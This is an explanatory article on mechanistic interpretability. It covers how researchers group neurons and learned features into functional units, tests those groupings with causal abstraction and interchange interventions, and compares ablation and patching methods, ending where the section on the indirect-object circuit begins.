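# Grouping the components of a neural network into functional units

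## The parts of a language model and why researchers group them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to investigate the finished network much as they would a natural object. A large language model has hundreds of thousands or millions of small internal parts, far too many to explain one by one. Researchers therefore group the parts, state one function for each group, and describe the network as a smaller system of these groups.

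### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

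The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector but adds to it. If r₀ is the vector that enters the first layer, then layer i computes

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ comes from the layer's attention block and mᵢ from its MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads, and each head weighs the earlier tokens and copies information from the ones with the highest weights. The MLP block works on one position at a time, and its working parts are neurons.

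In most recent models, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u. Its activation is σ(g)·u, where σ is a function that is close to zero when g is strongly negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Since u can be negative, a neuron can push along its vector or against it, and many researchers count these two "poles" as separate units. Qwen3-8B, a small model by present standards, has 442,368 neurons, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a catalogue of what happens when each neuron is pushed alone.

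### Candidates for the starting unit

A component is any small part that an analysis starts from. Attention heads and neurons are the obvious candidates because the architecture already defines them. But training doesn't ensure that each neuron has a single function. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the standard example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

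The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. A network could therefore represent more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction. Properties that occur together would interfere a little, but the interference stays small as long as most properties are absent most of the time. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is observed in neurons, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. A network with enough room to give each property a perpendicular direction could still have polysemantic neurons if those directions didn't line up with the neurons.

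Conversely, one job, such as recalling a fact, may involve many neurons or heads in several layers, so a complete description of any one of them would explain little about how the model does that job.

These worries led researchers to train substitutes for neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes a vector from inside the model, often the residual stream at one layer, converts it into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, a learned variable that ideally responds to one recognisable property of the text. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it imitates a step of computation, whereas an autoencoder only re-describes a state. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable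 LLM Feature Circuits* that this helps because an autoencoder feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and tracing a circuit (the part of the computation behind one behaviour) through all of them soon becomes unmanageable.

It is hard to judge which substitute is better in an ordinary model, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model where the answer is largely known. They trained a five-layer network on simple children's stories and allowed only a few neurons to be active at a time, which pushed the neurons to specialise. Transcoders recovered the vectors of these neurons with 52.6% higher cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree) than sparse autoencoders did. When they compressed the sparse MLP into an ordinary dense one, superposition appeared. This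 shows that superposition can occur, but it doesn't establish whether superposition dominates in large models.

Each choice of unit involves trade-offs. Attention heads are few, but each is large and may do several things. Neurons are numerous, but using them introduces no approximation. Learned features can be more specific than either, but they require a training run and never reproduce the model exactly. They also rest on the assumption that a direction represents a concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives reason to doubt this assumption. It reports a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A newer option is to split the weight matrices, the learned numbers that stay the same for every input, into simple pieces called parameter subcomponents.

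### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Most researchers had considered it settled that neurons are poor units of analysis, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still describes them as "densely entangled". Several groups reexamined that conclusion in 2026.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentence openings such as "The parents", where the next verb should be "are", not "is". They ranked neurons by estimated contribution to that choice, kept the top ones, and ablated the rest by setting them to their average activation. Then they measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. This is one measure of faithfulness, which is how well a simplified description matches the real network. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice. Keeping about 200 preserved nearly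 all of the preference, and ablating only those 200 nearly eliminated it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller at the same level of faithfulness.

Neurons did worse than features in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues attribute their different result to two technical choices. Previous work had measured the output of the MLP block, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the activations before that matrix made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a more accurate method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap. The verb test is narrow, using only templated sentences and two candidate words, but it removes the main quantitative argument for features in circuit tracing.

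In October, Cammarata made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Based on preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer architectures, and also interprets the remaining oddities differently, by looking at how neurons develop. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The finished neuron would seem to detect an arbitrary mixture, but its history shows that each addition was related to something it already detected.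 Cammarata says the 90% figure is soft because it depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what the auditor considers one thing.

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs ("experts"). Deleting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to rule out, though, so a description can pass this test and still be wrong about passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron.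 Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Those sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, which measured the share of neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The number also rose with model size in the study's other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models.

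Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron contributes when it fires, rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a recalled fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread across neurons and still be readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to pick out relevant neurons.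 Those neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the same models. They found that many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In late layers, these copies were a minority of the features but produced over half of all feature activations. The other features were less stable. When they trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were copies of neurons. The copies also accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder and the real MLP in how their outputs respond to small changes in input.

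Shabalin and Piotrowski also found real evidence favoring learned features over neurons. The transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one late layer, while the transcoder had features specific to red, each blending two to four neurons. Neurons were about as clean as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly worse over the wider range. The researchers remain unsure whether the model itself uses the extra features that transcoders find.

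Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that the compression takes place in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are things to write into it, and not among the neurons. This would reconcile much of the above. If so, clean neurons would not guarantee clean connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfectly understood components must share the residual stream's limited dimensions. As a side effect, some of the apparent connections between them do nothing useful or do slight harm.

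On current evidence, neurons are a reasonable place to start for strong activations in the middle and late layers, and learned features are still worth the extra effort for rare and very specific patterns, though the description is long with either one.

### From components to functional units

Arora and colleagues faced this problem of length when they gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a question whose answer requires going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their automatic method returned 257 neurons for this one prompt. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The six labels are quick to read, and they match groups that Anthropic researchers had earlier found with learned features in a different model. The match is less surprising because Arora and colleagues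 were replicating that study and chose the neurons themselves. They list the lack of a principled way to cluster neurons as a limitation of their work.

Each of the six is a functional unit, meaning a group of components described as one thing with one stated function. In an attribution graph, which maps how components contributed to one another on one prompt, such a group is called a supernode. In software, a programmer can similarly use a module called "sort by date" without reading its code, because the name describes its input and output. The programming language also keeps the module's inner variables out of reach of the rest of the program, so other code can't depend on them by accident. In a neural network, by contrast, whatever a neuron adds to the residual stream is available to every later layer, whether or not it fits the label that a researcher has given the neuron's group.

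A researcher who calls some components a functional unit claims that they act together, that they do a particular job, and that nothing else about them matters. Writers often treat these three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that parts act together, which only requires showing that they are active on the same inputs or contribute to the same answer. The six neurons of the "state" group had high attribution scores on the Dallas prompt and similar descriptions. But when Arora and colleagues scaled the neurons' activations up or down, the model's top answer did not change, so the group's function was not well supported, even though there was good evidence that the neurons belonged together.

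Evidence for what a group does has to come from intervening on it. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons represent the identity of the state. Intervening on the other four groups also changed the top answer in ways that fitted their labels. These results support each label only for one prompt and one intervention strength, which Arora and colleagues selected for each group from a range.

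Grouping components shortens a description by claiming that nothing else about the members matters, so a reader can forget them and keep the label. That is also the hardest claim to support. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group has a description that is mainly about Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. The difference may be harmless on a question about Dallas, but the label would mislead on a question about Houston. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role connected with tornadoes, which a study of ordinary text could easily miss. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) observed that rare cases are a large part of what the field set out to explain, since the original hope was to anticipate unexpected behaviour, including on inputs unlike the training data.

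## What makes a simplified description correct: causal abstraction

If a label captures everything that matters about a group of neurons, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict what the network will do when the group changes. Suppose a few neurons represent the state in the question about Dallas. Giving them the activations they have on a question about a Californian city should then change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The theory of causal abstraction makes such predictions precise. A simpler model is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the two have matching effects.

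Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out a general version of the theory for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025). They point out that people can read off all of a network's weights and activations, and so know every low-level causal fact about it, but don't understand the principles behind its behaviour. A simple algorithm could provide that understanding only if it describes what happens inside the network as well as giving the same answers.

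### The definition step by step

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, a, b and c. A researcher suspects that a group of its neurons, G, holds the sum a + b.

The theory treats the network as a causal model, which consists of variables and a mechanism for each one. The variables are the activations of the neurons, including the input and output neurons. A neuron's mechanism is the rule that computes its activation from the activations of earlier neurons. A researcher intervenes on a neuron by replacing its mechanism with a fixed value, such as 0.7, and letting the rest of the network run as usual. This causal model of individual neurons is called the low-level model, L.

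The high-level model, H, has the same form but far fewer variables. For the adding network it has the three inputs, one intermediate variable P and an output O:

P = a + b

O = P + c

An alignment between the two models has two parts. The first is a partition, which divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping cells, one for each high-level variable. Any remaining low-level variables go into a leftover cell, which has no counterpart in the high-level model. In the example, the cell for P is G. The second part is a map for each high-level variable, which turns a pattern of activations in its cell into one of its values. Every pattern that occurs in G when a + b is 9 has to map to P = 9.

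Together, these maps translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues call this translation τ. The alignment also translates interventions, by a second map ω: forcing G into a pattern that stands for 9 corresponds to setting P to 9. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

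On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the outcome. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the high-level model. The two results must match. Later papers, such as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), call this a commutative condition because the order of intervening and abstracting doesn't matter.

The rule against overlapping cells looks too strict for real networks, where one neuron may help represent several things. Geiger and colleagues address this by changing the coordinates before assigning variables to cells. In one example, two neurons store two binary inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The neurons hold about 0.94 and −0.34 for the input (1, 0), and about 0.34 and 0.94 for (0, 1), so each neuron mixes the two inputs. Reversing the rotation gives two new variables that hold one input each and can go into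 separate cells. No information is lost, because a rotation is reversible. The right rotation for a trained network isn't known in advance, but a method called distributed alignment search can learn one.

### Swapping values in the adding network

An interchange intervention runs the adding network on a base input while holding G at the activations recorded on a source input. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the output is 6 and P is 3 in the high-level model, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which the output is 15 and P is 9. In the high-level model, the same intervention sets P to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, which neither input gives by itself.

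Any other answer refutes the hypothesis and is a clue to how it is wrong. If the network still answers 6, G has no influence on the result. If it answers 15, G carries c as well. An answer of 9 would suggest that G carries only one of the three numbers.

An answer of 12 doesn't show which two of the three numbers the group carries. Each number in the source input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base input, so a group that carries any two of them would produce 12. The source input (2, 4, 7) would give a different answer for each combination of numbers the group might carry.

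| What the group carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 10 |
| a and b | 12 | 9 |
| a and c | 12 | 11 |
| b and c | 12 | 12 |
| a, b and c | 15 | 13 |

Suppose that two sets of neurons both track a + b, but the later layers use only one of them. A researcher who picks the unused set as G can read a + b from it perfectly. The high-level model also predicts every ordinary output correctly, including 6 for the base input and 15 for the source input. Yet after the swap the network still outputs 6, so the description is wrong about how the network gets its answer. Testing more ordinary inputs would not reveal this mistake.

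Even a group that passes every swap may not have done the addition. If some of its neurons hold a and others hold b, later layers can add the two and produce the same outputs as if the group had added them. The high-level model is still correct in that case, because only the sum affects the answer. To find out where the addition takes place, the researcher needs to use a finer high-level model, with a variable for a alone, and check whether swapping some part of G changes a without changing b.

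### What the high-level model leaves out

Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to dropping the variables in the leftover cell, merging the variables within each remaining cell into one, and merging values that count as the same. For the adding network, this means ignoring the neurons outside the chosen cells, treating the neurons of G as a single variable, and counting a sum of 9 as the same value whether it came from 4 + 5 or 2 + 7. The simplified description must preserve the effect of each remaining variable on the others, even for combinations of values that no ordinary input produces, such as a = 1, b = 2 and P = 9.

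Merging patterns into one value is a mistake if they affect later layers differently, as the patterns for 4 + 5 and 2 + 7 might. Dropping variables is also risky, because it assumes that they can vary without affecting the relations that remain. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) call this a strong empirical claim in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They note that in most practical versions of causal abstraction, researchers choose the relevant variables without checking that the others are inert.

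A description can also keep too much detail. Geiger and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson causes the pecking is misleading because it suggests that the bird would not peck at scarlet. "Red" is the better description because it names the property that determines whether the bird pecks.

One computation can have several correct abstractions. Bubble sort, for example, repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Geiger and colleagues first drop the individual comparisons and keep only the state of the list after each pass. They then keep only the original list and the sorted one. This coarser model doesn't show how the sorting works, but it may be all that a user of the program needs.

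### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report how often they do. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

IIA = swaps with matching outputs ÷ swaps tested

If a, b and c each run from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. A group that carries exactly a + b scores 100%. The unused copy of a + b scores 6.7%, because swapping it never changes the output, and no change is the correct prediction in the 6.7% of pairs where the base and the source have the same a + b. A group that carries only a scores 10%, because swapping it gives the predicted result whenever the two inputs have the same b. These chance scores would be higher with fewer possible values, so an accuracy figure means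 little without the score that a useless group would get on the same pairs.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate a perfect score on a small network whose weights they wrote by hand. The network takes two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and its output compares them. Each of these two variables corresponds to a cell of four hidden neurons. If the first pair in the base input matches and the second doesn't, the answer is "false". Replacing the first cell's activations with those from a source input whose first pair doesn't match should change the answer to "true". With three shapes there are only 81 inputs, so the researchers could check every swap, including the 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, and the network's outputs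 always matched the high-level model's.

Nobody can run every possible swap on a language model. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high IIA supports a proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction. The swaps also cover only activation patterns that the network produces on some input, so *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats "interchange abstraction" as a weaker relation than constructive abstraction. Limiting swaps to these patterns is reasonable, though, because a pattern from a real input has a definite meaning in the high-level model, whereas an arbitrary pattern may have none.

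A more serious weakness is that IIA compares only outputs. A high-level model with several intermediate variables can get the final answer right after each swap and still be wrong about how those variables affect one another. Neurons outside the chosen groups may also influence the computation in ways that the swaps never reveal.

Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten simulated systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known, including a gas of particles, the MOS 6502 processor and a transformer compiled from a known program. They compared more than thirty measures on correct descriptions and on deliberately broken ones. Measures based on causal abstraction did best overall, but IIA detected the fault in only two of six experiments with subtle faults. The team's own measure, causal abstraction error, detected it in all six. This measure averages the mismatch between the system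 and its description over many interventions, and it also disturbs the variables that the description leaves out. In two of the experiments, only versions of the measure that did this detected the fault. The same team designed both the faults and this measure, and it constructed each correct alignment by hand, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a perfect IIA as proof that a description is correct.

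More encouragingly, the researchers found that about 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct description from a broken one for most of the systems. When a description is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the number of interventions needed to detect the error grows in proportion to 1/p and doesn't depend on the network's depth or width. They confirmed this only on small compiled transformers with sequences of up to 15 tokens. If it holds more widely, the rarity of a description's errors is a bigger obstacle to testing it than the size of the network.

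### Exact and approximate abstraction

Under the exact definition, a single failed intervention shows that the high-level model is not an abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version, for which the researcher chooses a way to score how similar two states are, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a statistic that combines the scores into one number. IIA is the special case that scores each swap 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and averages the scores. Other researchers compare probabilities instead, for instance with KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

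These choices can considerably change how accurate a high-level model appears. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that adds any two whole numbers and a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten. The translation rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, so 12 + 25 becomes 10 + 20. The high-level answer is 30, which matches the true answer, 37, rounded down. For 17 + 25, the high-level answer is again 30, but the true answer, 42, rounds down to 40. This error of 10 occurs whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more, which is 45% of the time. The high-level model is therefore exactly right 55% of the time, off by 4.5 on average, and off by 10 at worst.

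A description can be more or less faithful in this sense, and the right way to measure faithfulness depends on the purpose. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a description to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input, while a looser description is enough on others. Average faithfulness over typical text would be a poor measure for someone worried about rare but dangerous behaviour, because a description could fail on every dangerous input and still score almost as well.

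### Richer descriptions and more accurate ones

A researcher can easily get a perfect score by claiming very little. A high-level model of the adding network whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum, a + b + c, can pass every swap, but it doesn't show the order in which the network adds the numbers. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself. Between these extremes, each variable added to the high-level model makes it more informative but also adds a claim that could be false.

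Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied this trade-off in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They fine-tuned it until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then tested seven high-level models, each with a single intermediate variable: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. For each layer and high-level model, they searched the residual stream for a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved like the variable under swaps.

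Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, each in its own subspace. By layer 11, only the complete sum remained. In between, no informative high-level model was fully accurate. Of the models based on the three partial sums, the one that used the sum of the first two numbers was the most accurate. The researchers think this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number, it can use the first but not yet the third. At a middle layer, the network seemed to have reached different stages of the algorithm for different inputs.

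This makes a middling score hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the high-level model might be mostly right, or it might be thoroughly misleading but often give the right answer. Pîslar and colleagues combine several high-level models to address this. A combined model assigns each input to one of several simple models, or to the trivial model with only the complete sum if none of the others explains it. Its strength is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model, and its faithfulness is its IIA. To build one, the researchers record which pairs of inputs pass swaps in both directions. They start with the inputs that pass most often and add more as long as the accuracy stays above a chosen threshold.

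On the addition task at layer 7, combined models explained more inputs than any single model when the required accuracy was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, the advantage disappeared. The second task was to evaluate short logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. The network might work outwards from the innermost part of an expression, or it might first rewrite the expression using De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (not X and Y)" into "X or not Y". At layer 10, when perfect accuracy was required, single models explained at most half of the inputs, while one type of combination explained 75% and another 88%. At 80% accuracy, all single and combined models explained every input.

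The method somewhat inflates its results because it selects inputs for their success in the same swaps it then counts, and it counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same simple model. Even a poor high-level model will look good on some subset of inputs if the inputs can be chosen freely. A more useful test is whether researchers can identify that subset in advance.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, address this by training a classifier to predict whether a high-level model will work on a new input. They first tried it on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate "(A and B) or C". At one place in layer 7, a variable meant to hold the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, most of the successes came from inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the answer is C, which was all that this part of the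 network represented, so the 78% score had made a partial result look nearly complete. The researchers started from a high-level model with only an output and, by repeating the procedure, recovered the whole structure of the computation.

Gemma-2-2B-Instruct showed a similar pattern when it had to recall who did what from a list of ten short statements. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. This predicted the model's behavior well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for those in the middle. The overall score was mediocre, but sorting the cases showed when the description applies.

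The third case, about facts in Llama-3.1-8B, is weaker. A subspace meant to hold the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3%. Li and colleagues found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities within which about 98% of swaps succeeded. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, so even a subspace with no influence would produce successful swaps. The researchers conclude that the subspace distinguishes a few large clusters and does not represent language in general.

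### Origins of the theory and a related agenda

Causal abstraction began as a way to relate causal models of any kind, and researchers have also applied it to weather and brains. In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations, which define when two causal models with different variables are consistent descriptions of the same system. Their definition did not require any particular relation between the two sets of variables. In 2019 Beckers and Halpern required each high-level variable to correspond to its own cluster of low-level variables, which made the theory one about grouping. That same year, they and Eberhardt proposed an approximate version that measures how good a high-level model is by its largest error.

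*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied these ideas to networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences. The researchers took 1,000 examples, linked two examples if swaps between them succeeded in both directions, and looked for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap can break up a set. IIA replaced the set with an average a year later. The newer work on combined models and sorted inputs returns to the original idea but allows some failures, up to 2% of pairs in Li and colleagues' work. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a similar history and credits distributed alignment search with making the approach practical for large language models.

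Jenner, in *Research agenda*, a plan for formalising abstractions of computations, starts from computer programs instead of causal models. Jenner describes a computation as a set of memory states and a function f that carries out one step. An abstraction is a function α that keeps only part of the information in a state. It is consistent if there is some simpler step function g such that, for every state m,

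α(f(m)) = g(α(m))

Suppose each step adds 7 to a number. The last digit is a consistent abstraction because it determines the next last digit. When 48 becomes 55, for example, the 8 is enough to work out the final 5. The first digit is not a consistent abstraction, because 41 becomes 48 while 48 becomes 55, so a 4 can be followed by either a 4 or a 5.

The condition has the same form as the one for causal abstraction, with ordinary steps of the computation in place of interventions. Jenner notes this similarity and hopes to find a framework that covers both. Jenner's aim is somewhat different from that of Geiger and colleagues, who want to determine whether a particular algorithm that the researcher proposes faithfully describes a network. Jenner would like to characterise all the abstractions of a computation and then pick out the useful ones automatically, whether or not people can understand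 them. Dividing a network into modules is the clearest example in the agenda, but Jenner hopes there are useful kinds of abstraction that nobody has thought of yet.

Consistency alone can't identify useful abstractions. The complete computation is a consistent abstraction of itself, and an abstraction with a single state that records nothing is also consistent. Jenner therefore adds that an abstraction should be as small or simple as possible and should help predict the aspects of the output that someone cares about. Jenner concedes that these terms are vague and hide most of the difficulty. An update to the post reports that a unique minimal abstraction always exists under one natural ordering, but describes this as unimportant progress. If consistency has to be exact, the smallest abstraction that predicts the output may often be the whole computation. The agenda does not yet cover approximate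 consistency, or cases where many steps of the computation correspond to one step of the abstraction. It contains no theorems or experiments.

Jenner also asks why a simplified description should match the inside of the network, a question that applies equally to causal abstraction. A short program guaranteed to behave almost like the network would be very useful, even if it worked completely differently. Jenner hypothesizes that copying the internal structure is the most practical way to get a simple model that stays accurate across many inputs. For one narrow kind of input, it would be easier to train a smaller model to imitate the network, but there would be no guarantee that the smaller model agreed with the network on other inputs. Jenner offers little evidence for the hypothesis beyond its plausibility and a few examples.

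## Testing a proposed group by intervening on the network

A researcher can test whether a group of components performs its proposed function by running the network, overwriting some activations partway through, and comparing the output with the normal one. The test produces a number that depends on the network, the prompts and the proposed group, and also on the replacement activations the researcher chooses and how they score the output.

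### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Suppose an attention head writes the number 12 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 8 when it is singular, and both kinds of sentence are equally common. There are three usual ways to ablate the head. Zero ablation replaces its number with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average over many prompts, which is 10. Resampling ablation replaces it with the head's number on another prompt, which is either 8 or 12.

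Zero ablation gives later layers a value that never occurs in normal operation. If they depend on the head contributing about 10 every time, the output may collapse even on prompts where singular and plural don't matter. Mean ablation keeps this constant part and removes only what varies, although the head never outputs 10 in normal operation either. Resampling uses only values that do occur, but it can give a singular sentence the signal for a plural one, which may cause errors in later layers. Adversarial ablation, a stricter variant, searches for the replacements that do the most damage.

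Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work equally well without it. A resampled activation has all the usual properties of the component's activations but no connection to the right answer.

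Mean ablation and resampling ablation both need a set of reference prompts, and neither removes information that all of those prompts share. If every reference sentence had a plural subject, both methods would replace the head's value with 12, its value for plural subjects, and leave the plural signal intact.

### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and an altered prompt replaces the names with three unrelated ones. If copying an attention head's activation from the altered run into the original run weakens the preference for "Mary", the head was carrying information relevant to that answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation restores the right answer in the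 altered run. An interchange intervention is the same operation, but the result is compared with the prediction of a high-level model.

Patching a head changes the input to every later component, so the result doesn't show which of them use its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which changes what a sending head passes to a chosen receiver and holds the other attention heads between the two at their original values. The layers after the receiver then run as usual. If the model's output changes, the sender affects it through that receiver.

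Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change between the two prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. The gradient can vary between the two prompts, so a more accurate version, integrated gradients, averages it over several intermediate points.

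### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating a group tests whether the network needs it. Ablating everything else tests whether the group is enough by itself. Arora and colleagues put both tests on one scale. Let m(X) be the network's score on the task when only the components in X keep their normal activations, M the whole network, C the proposed circuit and ∅ the empty circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

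completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and either can do the task alone, each copy will have a faithfulness of 1 but a completeness far from 0. Conversely, a component that every computation passes through may be necessary for a task but unable to do any of it alone.

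Ablating almost any large set of components does some damage, so a test of necessity needs a control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared accuracy after ablating a circuit with accuracy after ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, across six tasks and five models. Ablating circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks usually lowered accuracy more than ablating the random sets. But with one of the two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, and with the other method the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks shared most of their MLP blocks, so they were necessary for their tasks but not specific to them.

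Circuits made of single neurons, by contrast, were specific but varied widely between prompts. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt, compared with 78–89% for heads and MLP blocks. These conclusions also held under mean ablation.

Random sets are also easy to beat in tests of sufficiency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit ranks above all 100. A circuit for a different task is a harder and more informative comparison.

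### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

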